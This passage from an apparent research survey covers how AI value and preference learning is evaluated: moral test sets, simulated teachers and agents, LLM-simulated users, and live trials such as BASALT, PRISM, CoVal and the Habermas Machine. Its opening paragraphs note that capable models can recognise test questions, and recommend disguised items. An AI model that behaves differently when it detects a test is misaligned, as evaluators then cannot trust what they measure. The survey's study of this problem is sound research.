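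Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help, because they are just as recognisable. Keeping the items secret doesn't help either, because a model can recognise a question as a test without having seen it before. Rewording an item helps only if the new version looks like ordinary use. In the wedding-dress case, a designer could drop options A and B and have a user send a photograph of the dress while asking for help with the seating plan. The score could then depend on what the system says about the dress without being asked, or on how much its behaviour differs between the original question and the disguised one.

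The essay recommends hiding dilemmas in this way, inside long conversations or in tasks a system carries out by itself. It concedes that this costs considerably more than asking direct questions. Raters also need longer to read each item, so the same budget covers fewer items or raters. Hiding the dilemmas may also stop working, because the essay notes that researchers have found more capable models recognise tests more often.

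### What small tests can do

Most of these problems can affect large tests too. Adding items reduces the effect of luck but does little about memorised answers, shortcuts, weak scoring rules or recognisable questions. The *Moral Stories* test set had 2,000 cases but missed a weakness that 188 edited cases revealed.

A small test can be better built because a designer can check every item by hand. She can write several versions of each scenario, make sure the honest reply isn't always the longer one, and ask raters whether an edit really changes the answer. This is impractical for a benchmark with 100,000 items, which usually has to rely on hired writers or a language model. The designer of a small test can also write new items with little work when the old ones leak.

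Small tests also allow many raters per item. Schröder and colleagues had about 187 people rate each version of each scenario, so the average ratings were accurate to about 0.15 points on a nine-point scale. A few unusual raters therefore can't explain the drop in the models' correlations. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against small sets of human answers for every new use.

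A small test is much better at showing that a system has failed to learn something than at showing that it has succeeded. If a model rates freeing rightfully convicted prisoners as highly as freeing wrongfully convicted ones, a single pair of items shows that it has missed a distinction people care about. But a system that goes wrong in 5% of situations has a 21% chance of answering 30 randomly chosen items without a mistake.

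## Tests on simulated people whose values are known

The benchmarks described so far score systems against human answers, which nobody can check against what the person actually values. Some researchers avoid this problem by testing algorithms on artificial agents. The experimenter programs an agent with values and with biases such as impatience or carelessness, then lets an algorithm observe or question the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the agent's behaviour would fit other values too, but the experimenter knows the right ones and can compare them with those the algorithm infers.

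### Inferring what a tempted agent wants

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early example. Its simulated agents walk around a grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also be impatient in a way that makes it change its mind. An impatient agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of its impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

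One agent, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to her and donuts are worth 6, k is 1, and she starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the cafe. At the start, donuts are worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the cafe is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she heads for the cafe. At the donut shop's door, donuts are worth 6 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth about 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will switch. Beth, a "sophisticated" agent with similar tastes, foresees the switch and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

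The learner calculates how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness is to produce the observed route, and favours those that predict it well. From Alice's route, it infers that either she acts largely at random, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than donuts.

In another example, an agent eats donuts on two occasions and goes to the cafe on a third, taking Beth's detour. A learner that assumes the agent does what it wants, apart from random slips, concludes that the agent prefers donuts and that the cafe visit was a slip. If the agent was avoiding temptation, that conclusion is the reverse of the truth. The learner that allows for impatience treats the detour as a sign of self-control and assigns a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe.

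Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. They count this as agreement with their model, but with only 50 people the margin of error is about 14 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. A separate experiment with 120 people supports the model better. After seeing an agent choose the cafe on two earlier trips, they judged temptation the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation the best explanation of Beth's.

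These comparisons use observers' guesses as the reference standard, so they give up the main advantage of an artificial agent, which is that its values are known. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative as a priority. Their learner is also limited to the explanations they gave it. If someone took the long route because she enjoys walking, the learner might infer that she was avoiding donuts.

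### Teachers that make mistakes

A simulated teacher is a program that answers a learning algorithm's questions in place of a person, using values its designers chose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated teachers to compare algorithms that train simulated robots to do tasks like walking or pressing a button. The algorithm shows the teacher two short clips of the robot and asks which is better. The teacher bases its answer on the task's official score, which the algorithm is never given. The researchers measure how well the trained robot does on that score. They say that using real people would make testing too slow. One experiment used 2,000 questions per run, and they repeated runs ten times.

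The benchmark has one perfect teacher and five with a single departure from it:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher score |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it wavers most when the scores are close |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips score poorly |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their scores are close |
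| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 90% of the weight of the next, so the end of a clip counts most |

Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PEBBLE has the robot practise varied movements before the teacher gives any feedback, and re-scores the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO is an updated version of an older method, and they added the same practice stage to it to make the comparison fair. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, so testing with only a perfect teacher would have made them look more dependable than they were. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the teachers that could declare ties or skip comparisons produced better results than the perfect one. This may be because a perfect teacher must prefer one clip even when two are almost equally good, which makes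 a trivial difference look important.

The mistaken teacher gets 10% of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, whereas people in the kidney surveys departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on easy items and 14% on hard ones. The noisy teacher is more realistic in that it also errs more often on hard comparisons. However, its answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which both algorithms use to interpret them. The algorithms often did poorly with the noisy teacher anyway, and might do worse with a person whose answers don't fit the formula.

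Every teacher in B-Pref also works from one fixed score for each task, so the benchmark can't show how an algorithm performs when people want different things or when someone changes her mind. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts all five imperfect teachers to test how well its method handles flawed human feedback.

### Errors that the algorithm doesn't expect

Changing the kind of error can change which algorithm performs best. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and remove random errors, with simulated teachers whose errors depended on the clips they compared. For example, one teacher was more likely to be wrong when two clips looked alike, as a person might be. When 10% to 40% of the answers were wrong, algorithms that made no attempt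 to remove errors beat RIME in most of these settings. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to distinguish from real preferences. But on a walking task, RIME performed better with errors linked to the force of the robot's movements than with random ones.

A teacher that follows the official score can also miss things that people notice. In one maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), a person could see that a robot was facing the wrong way, but the simulated teacher couldn't take this into account. The human answers came from the researchers themselves, who often disagreed with the simulated teacher. On some easy tasks, two older methods did worse with the human answers than with the simulated ones, and the paper warns that tests with simulated teachers can be misleading.

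Other comparisons show smaller or opposite differences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient on most tasks. Human answers did better on one task, apparently because people had been told to favour a robot that stood upright. The method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with people, but on one walking task its score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports a method that did much worse with the simulated teacher than with people. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result.

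### Why a less rational teacher can be more informative

A teacher's mistakes can also help a learner work out how much better one option is than another. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), a learner chooses which of several simulated teachers to ask. The teachers all have the same values and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value between options A and B multiplied by β. Each teacher has its own β, and a higher β makes a teacher more reliable. Suppose the learner already knows that A is better, but not whether the gap is 2 or 3. A teacher with a β of 4 picks A more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, so the learner finds out almost nothing about the gap from its answers. A teacher with a β of 1 picks A 88% of the time if the gap is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the learner can tell the two apart with enough answers.

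A more rational teacher is better when the learner's estimates don't yet show which option is preferable. Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers, whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants that differed in cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each of 100 questions, the learner selected the teacher whose answer was expected to improve its estimates most. Selecting teachers this way worked better than always using the most rational one, choosing one at random, or always using one with a β of 1. The learner tended to select more rational teachers first and less rational ones later.

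The method relies on the experimenters telling the learner each teacher's β. A low β can look like a small difference in value, just as inattention can in Xing's model. If the learner thinks β is twice its true value, it will estimate the difference at half its true size. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not know β, and that their model leaves out systematic biases and differences in taste. If some teachers liked spicy food and others hated it, the learner could wrongly conclude from their disagreement that spiciness hardly matters.

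### One agent with conflicting preferences

The agents in these experiments may make mistakes, but the experimenter gives them consistent values. By contrast, Stuart Armstrong's essay *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot with conflicting preferences that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. For a red cube, it prefers the cube bin to the egg bin with a strength of 20, the cube bin to the floor with a strength of 12, and the floor to the egg bin with a strength of 12. The last two preferences imply a difference of 24 between the bins, not 20.

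Armstrong's method looks for a single set of scores that fits these preferences as well as possible. If the floor scores 0, the cube bin u and the egg bin −u, his result of 10.46 is the value of u that minimises

20 × (2u − 20)² + 24 × (u − 12)².

The formula squares the mismatch between the scores and each preference and gives stronger preferences more weight. An earlier essay, *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, explains that he stopped simply adding the weighted preferences because this could give A and B the same score even if the agent preferred A in the only direct comparison between them.

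The robot also has preferences about its preferences. It wants to treat cubes and eggs alike and to care only about the bins, which cancels its dislike of leaving objects on the belt. But its preferences don't cover purple cubes. Armstrong suggests that the robot could ignore a purple cube, treat it as a partly red cube or put it in a bin of its own. So even the person who wrote all the robot's preferences has no single correct answer to score a learner against.

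The essay works through a calculation but doesn't test a learner. It also assumes that machine learning could identify the unimportant variations in the robot's answers, which is one of the hardest parts of studying real people.

### Giving real people a known goal

Researchers could also ask real people to pursue a goal that can be measured exactly. In a comment collected in *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*, a forum user known as P. suggested recording beginners as they try to get the highest score in a video game. A learning system would see what the players saw and did, but not their scores. It would then play the game itself, and its score would be the benchmark result. Beginners play badly, so a system that copied them would also do badly. To do better, it would have to work out what they were trying to achieve. In a harder version, the system would play alongside a program that imitates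 a human player and try to raise that player's score.

This proposal uses real mistakes, so the designers don't have to invent them. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who replied to P., pointed out that suitable recordings of people playing Atari games already existed. He thought the field lacked a common standard and most researchers had moved on to pairwise comparisons and language models. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, doubted that advanced AI would have trouble learning human values and thought the work was a lower priority.

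A contributor to the forum thread *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?* found a game score a dull substitute for human values and preferred games with aesthetic choices. Those choices might reveal more about a player, but they have no exact score to check the system against. Even in a game with a score, some players may ignore their instructions and explore for fun. A system could also use its knowledge of other games to guess how this one awards points. Designers could test for this by giving players an unusual goal, such as losing as quickly as possible.

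Beginners also improve as they play, which makes their goals harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer can limit the error in its estimate of a learner's values by assuming a specific formula for the learner's mistakes, such as the one with β above. Even with recordings of real mistakes, the algorithm would still need to assume something about how people make them.

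### Language models as simulated people

Many recent benchmarks use a language model as the simulated person. The designer writes a profile of someone's preferences, and the model plays that person in conversation while another system tries to discover what they want. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) simulates a user who answers questions but volunteers nothing. In one task, when the designers let the user comment on drafts and ask for changes, success rates rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. The score therefore depends heavily on how much the designer assumes people will volunteer.

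In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals only what a question asks for and gives the same kind of answer if the question is repeated. If a question doesn't match anything in the profile, the user gives a stock reply, such as "I haven't decided yet". The benchmark therefore can't test how a system handles people who contradict themselves. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, 96.6% of the simulated user's replies stuck to the profile and answered only what was asked. This shows that the model follows its instructions, not that real people would answer the same way. *AcCoRD* (2026) lets the user's preferences change during a task, which is more realistic, although the designers still decide how they change.

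Researchers also ask language models to imitate particular people, and can then compare the imitation with the real person. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then imitated each person, using their demographic details and their own description of their values. The chatbots' overall popularity in the simulation correlated at 0.98 or higher with their popularity among the real people.

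The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. After reading a person's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, it was right 32% of the time, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A benchmark of whether a system has learned one person's values would therefore need a better simulation. Simulated groups can also be wrong about overall popularity. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), real and simulated people had the same first choice in only 53% of 78 design tasks.

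Using several language models doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models predict how people in 12 countries answered 60 survey questions. About 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six, so the models could agree closely and still be far off. Zerhoudi then used human answers from seven of the countries to correct the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19 to 13 percentage points, but it required the human data that simulations are supposed to replace.

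The risk of shared assumptions is greatest when the same model plays both the learner and the person. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways of learning a user's writing style from their edits to article summaries. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and also played the users. After just one edited summary, both methods beat a version that learned nothing. But that version did about as well as the others when the summaries were for chief executives, apparently because GPT-4o's usual style already matched the style it treated as suitable for executives. When Gröner and Chiou repeated the test with 30 people, only one method's summaries needed less editing over time. That result is doubtful because only eight people used the method, and they seemed to be just cutting sentences.

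## What learning methods ask of people, and trials with live participants

A simulated person can easily answer thousands of questions, but real people have limited time. Learning methods use that time in very different ways. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs only a record of what someone did, whereas an interviewer needs the person to answer questions for several minutes.

### The interaction each method needs

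The table compares seven ways of learning what people value:

| Method | Who chooses the question | Rounds needed | Can the person revise an answer? | Conflict it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | Nobody | One recording | Only by acting differently later | Gaps between words and actions, if both are on record |
| Collecting comparisons once | The designer | One | No | Disagreement between people, circular choices |
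| Choosing queries during learning | The algorithm | Many | Only if it asks again | Answers that clash with earlier ones |
| Acting alongside a person | Both, through what they do | Continuous | Yes, by correcting or stopping the machine | Changes of mind, instructions that clash with other goals |
| Open-ended interview | The interviewer | Several | Yes | Unstated conditions, indecision between values |
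| Written rules or rubrics | The designer sets the topic and people write the rules | One or more | Yes, by redrafting | Rules that clash with each other or with judgments of cases |
| Group deliberation | The organiser sets the topic and members raise points | At least two | Yes | Disagreement that remains after people hear each other |

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, sort methods for learning preferences by whether later questions depend on earlier answers, and by whether people label examples or use their own words. In active learning, an algorithm chooses each query (a question it puts to the person during learning) by how informative the answer would be, but the person still only labels examples. People who write instructions for a chatbot can use their own words, but they get no follow-up questions. An interview allows both free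 answers and follow-up questions.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together towards the person's goal, which only the person knows. The machine learns from what the person does, and it can also act to learn more, for example by pausing to see whether the person objects. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a conflict that this interaction could expose. Alice tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out and ask her to confirm. A record of her purchases would show only that she bought a necklace.

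The chance to revise an answer matters most when the first one was hasty. In an interview, a person can say "actually, it depends", but a one-off comparison records only the first choice. When a method learns only by observing behavior, someone who regrets an evening of television can show it only by behaving differently the next day. An observer who assumes that her goals are fixed will treat that difference as noise.

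### A contradiction that one question resolves

In one of Li, Tamkin and colleagues' interviews, a language model asked a participant about stealing a loaf of bread from a large corporation. The participant probably wouldn't mind if the thief were feeding a family, but would object if the thief wanted to get back at the corporation.

Suppose researchers had instead asked this person twice, "Is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread from a large corporation?" The first time, they pictured someone with a hungry family and answered yes. The second time, they pictured someone with a grudge and answered no. A simple learner that has only these two answers will estimate a 50% chance of yes. It will give the same estimate for a father with hungry children and for a sacked worker who wants revenge, so it assigns the person's real answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

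An interviewer can ask what was different the second time. If the person says it was the motive, the learner might predict yes with 90% probability for the father and 10% for the worker, which gives the person's actual answer a 90% probability in both cases. Repeating the original question another hundred times would only have made the 50% estimate more precise.

The person might reply instead that they pictured the same thing both times and can't decide. The follow-up question would then have shown that the person was undecided and that the estimate of 50% was right. The learner should still check any explanation against new cases before relying on it.

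### Why a fixed dataset can't compare the methods

Now suppose a benchmark tests both learners on recorded answers to the original question. The item doesn't mention a motive and half the answers are yes, so neither learner can get more than 50% right, even though the interviewer has discovered what explains the answers. The interviewer also couldn't ask its follow-up question during the test, because the dataset contains no answer to it.

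A dataset holds answers only to the questions its designers asked. An active learner can pick the 50 most useful comparisons from 1,000 recorded ones, but it can't ask a better one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to include active learning in their study, because they had 160,000 news articles for a test of reading preferences but no similar collection of cases about stealing bread. Datasets are even less suited to testing a machine that acts alongside a person, because the person's next action depends on what the machine has just done, and a recording contains only reactions to the machine used at the time.

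A fixed dataset also favours methods that need only the kind of data it contains. Training a reward model requires only choices between two replies. A method that interviews people has to turn what it learned into a choice between those same two replies, and gets no credit for learning about anything the replies have in common. Written explanations, which Community Alignment includes, help only partly because nobody can ask the rater about them. A simulated teacher can answer new questions, but only from the values and habits its designers gave it.

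### Letting people judge the finished systems

Researchers can avoid these limits by collecting any kind of human input they choose and having other people judge the results. The BASALT competition did this in 2021 with the video game Minecraft. Teams built programs to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals beside a village, and build a house in the village's style without damaging anything. The organisers described each task in plain English and provided no numerical reward, because qualities such as "scenic" are hard to express as a formula.

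Shah, Wild and colleagues chose Minecraft partly because many other games reveal their goals. They point out that in a typical Atari game, a program that makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies, so programs that only look for new experiences tend to score well without ever seeing the score. A test based on such a game could credit a method with learning from people when it had learned what to do from the game.

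Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted programs for all four tasks. Judges watched videos of two programs attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating formula converted thousands of these choices into scores with an average of 0. The organisers then retrained the leading programs, allowing each team up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.

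| Team | Human input used by the submitted program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Recorded demonstrations, about 82,000 labelled images and hand-written routines | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Recorded demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Recorded demonstrations | 0.55 |
| Organisers' example | Recorded demonstrations, copied directly | −0.21 |

None of the top three teams used the ten hours of live feedback. The team NotYourRL had planned to collect human comparisons of short clips but ran out of time, so it generated comparisons by rule instead, for example by always ranking a clip of a human player above a clip of the program. The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training with it didn't visibly improve the program's behaviour, and the team left it out. A benchmark that only tested predictions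 of those comparisons would have given this reward model a good score.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the next competition, in which KAIROS did ask people for comparisons during training. KAIROS scored −0.36 and came ninth of 11, slightly below the organisers' example at −0.32, although it won a prize for its research. The winning team scored 0.73 by writing rules for the parts of each task that people could easily specify and training models for the rest. Two expert human players scored above 2.

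The teams differed in programming skill and in how much of their own knowledge they wrote into their programs. The competition therefore compared whole systems and couldn't isolate the effect of asking people questions, so its results don't show that live comparisons are useless.

### Interviews against written descriptions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared ways of finding out what people want, allowing each person five minutes whatever the method. The 388 participants either wrote a description of their preferences, labelled examples, or answered questions from GPT-4. In some interviews GPT-4 made up cases for the person to judge, and in others it asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. The topics were which online articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each combination of method and topic had 19 to 31 participants.

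Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to predict their judgments. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes. Interviews beat written descriptions in six of ten comparisons of the final result and in seven of ten when speed counted. On the topic of stealing bread, the interviews helped GPT-4 predict people's answers, but none did significantly better than a written description. With about 30 people per method, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

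People didn't notice at first that their written descriptions were incomplete. Those who wrote about stealing bread rated their coverage of the subject 5.4 out of 7, then lowered it to 4.8 after seeing the new cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Simulated people would have been a poor substitute for real ones in this study, since they predicted which methods would work best for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question.

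Later researchers have asked people to reflect on their answers. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model guide 30 people through discussions in which they criticised examples of an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they preferred. A second model then used each person's discussion to judge new behaviour as that person would. It was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflection.

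That comparison may favour reflection. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the method, the version without reflection used the same people's answers from before they reflected. This removes differences between participants, but it also gives the reflective version more of each person's time and words. Another five minutes of ordinary questions might have helped just as much.

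### Letting people choose the subject or write the criteria

Researchers chose the subject in the interviews, but for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to chatbots about whatever they liked. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a sliding scale and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations.

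The ranking of the models depended on what people talked about and where they lived. One small model, zephyr-7b, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in conversations open to any subject, and claude-2 did the opposite. Another model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall. Even the model that people in the United States chose most often was their favourite only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside other models.

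Participants chose what to ask, which makes these regional differences hard to explain. A model may rank lower in one region because people there dislike its answers or because they ask about subjects it handles badly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues still found that people preferred different replies when they had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists. Researchers who reuse PRISM also cannot find out how a conversation would have gone with another model, because each one continued only with the model that the person had rated highest.

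In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people what a good chatbot reply should contain. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 requests. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning the data, the OpenAI researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. They also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request.

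The full version keeps conflicts that a ranking would hide. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should avoid moral and religious commentary, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The shorter version removes such conflicts, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Because the criteria are explicit, a reader can also remove one they disagree with and see whether the ranking of chatbots changes.

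The researchers tested the criteria on rankings that hadn't been used to write them, collected from 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. For 140 of the requests, people ranked three replies: the earlier favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally better. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the criteria ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the group, compared with 50% for guessing.

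One of the three replies had been written with the criteria in mind, so the 75% may not apply to ordinary replies. On the original replies, the criteria matched the group's order for only about 60% of pairs, even though the same people had written and rated them. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different sets of replies. They also warn that a chatbot trained to satisfy the criteria might learn to write long replies that mention every item superficially.

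### Statements written for a group

The methods so far involve questioning people one at a time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to write a statement that a whole group will endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The studies involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

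Members first write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses these predicted rankings to select a few to show the group. The members rank these statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and the members rank those too. One question takes about 15 minutes.

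In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's first statements with ones written by a participant acting as mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and nobody could criticise their drafts, so the result doesn't show how the full procedure compares with skilled human mediation.

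The criticisms improved the statements, and members preferred the revised one in about two thirds of cases. The effort members put into writing criticisms can't fully explain this preference. In a further experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote criticisms but the system used them for only some of the revised statements, and members ranked those statements higher. The criticisms also gave the minority more influence. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total. By a measure based on wording, they had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

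People can endorse a statement without agreeing with all of it. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse one because they think the process was fair. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports Volpe's objection that a system that searches for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Giving every method the same number of answers favours those that ask for long ones. Suppose a comparison takes ten seconds and an open-ended answer takes a minute. Five open-ended answers then take five minutes, and five comparisons take 50 seconds. A person could make 30 comparisons in those five minutes, which might provide more information than the five open-ended answers. A group of five that spends 15 minutes on one question uses 75 minutes of people's time, enough for 450 comparisons.

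Equal time is therefore a better starting point, though it ignores how tiring the questions are. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also asked about this, and participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing a description. The researchers propose adding the burden on people to the learner's error, with a weight for each. Which method is better then depends on the weight given to people's time. Suppose interviews take five minutes and leave an error of 30%, while comparisons take two minutes and leave 40%. If a minute counts as much as two percentage points of error, interviews have the lower total, at 40 against 44. If a minute counts as much as five points, comparisons have the lower total, at 50 against 55.

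If only the interview method uses a powerful language model, its success may come from what the model learned about people in training, so each method should have the same model and computing budget. Researchers should assign participants to methods at random and have them all judge the same new cases afterwards, in more than one format. Asking about some of those cases twice would show how much of each method's error comes from people changing their answers.

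An experiment in *From Weights to Words* (July 2026) meets some of these conditions. It randomly assigned 450 people who judged moral dilemmas, and another 449 who judged films, to one of three groups. In one group, a model stated in words the three main things it had inferred about each person's preferences, and the person could confirm or remove each one. This lets people correct the model's conclusions as well as their own answers. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest something similar for group statements. The system would show members how it expects them to vote, let them correct the prediction, and ask for more information when it is unsure.

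### Trials that are hard to repeat

Live trials cost much more than running a program on a dataset. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to nearly £16,000 for 1,500 people. Testing a new method under the same conditions means paying new participants. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the public consultation that led to new rules for allocating kidneys in the United States took 20 years. The Habermas Machine drafts statements in seconds, but *Habermolt*, a May 2026 paper, points out that this doesn't reduce the time people spend reading, writing and coming back for the next round.

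Repeating an evaluation can also give a different result. The BASALT organisers expected new judges to produce similar scores, but the gaps between the top three teams in 2021 were so small that Shah, Wang and colleagues thought another evaluation might reorder them. Judges that year called 80% of the matches a draw, compared with 27–44% in 2022. The programs had improved by then, but the organisers had also changed where they recruited judges. Scores from different years can't be compared directly, because each program's score depends on which others it competed against. Interviews conducted with a language model may also be hard to repeat, because the company may withdraw the model.

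### Questions that change people's views

Taking part in a trial can change the views it measures. Group members were more likely to be on the same side of an issue after using the Habermas Machine. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

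A benchmark that records opinions before the discussion will have a different reference standard from one that records them afterwards. The later opinions may be better considered, but they may also depend on how the system wrote its statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side the statements favoured. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation itself produces the convergence.

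To check whether GPT-4's interviews had changed people's views, Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared interviewees' later judgments with those of people who had written descriptions instead. The two groups gave similar answers, but only 91 people had answered questions about stealing bread and 30 had written about it, so a difference of up to about 20 points on any one case could have been due to chance. Writing a description may also change someone's mind, so a better check would include people who judge the cases without first being interviewed or writing a description. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that their ready-made criteria may have shaped what participants asked for.

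### Strategic answers

People may also give false answers to influence what happens next. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows how choosing questions during learning can reward such answers. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much Bob values a coin toss that pays $1 or nothing. She offers him a sure amount instead, starting near zero and raising it by a cent at a time until he accepts. She then picks one of his choices at random and pays him accordingly.

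If Bob values the coin toss at 50 cents, he would honestly accept an offer of about that amount. But if he holds out for 60 cents, he might get it, and otherwise he gets a coin toss that he values at 50. He gains by lying because his answers determine whether she makes a higher offer. If she asked about every amount regardless of his answers, lying could only lose him money.

Echenique and Prasad prove that remedies exist. Under fairly mild assumptions, people who value the coin toss more also demand more, so the experimenter can work out the true value from the reported one. Alternatively, a payment that depends only on the final choice can make answering honestly the best strategy, even when each question halves the range of possible values. The experimenter could then find Bob's value to within a cent in about seven questions.

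These remedies work by changing what people are paid. Raters usually earn a fixed fee, which gives them no reason to lie, but someone who wants chatbots to share their politics has a reason to lie that payment doesn't remove. The scoring method can limit how much they gain by lying. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that adding up how strongly people say they feel may reward those who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so nobody can claim to care far more than everyone else, but a false ranking can still change the winner, as it can with the Borda count.

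CoVal's full version gives a determined participant more influence. It weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a participant writes a criterion that nobody else rates and gives it a 10, its weight is 10, compared with 12 for a criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average. Asking several other people to rate every new criterion would reduce this influence but take more of their time.
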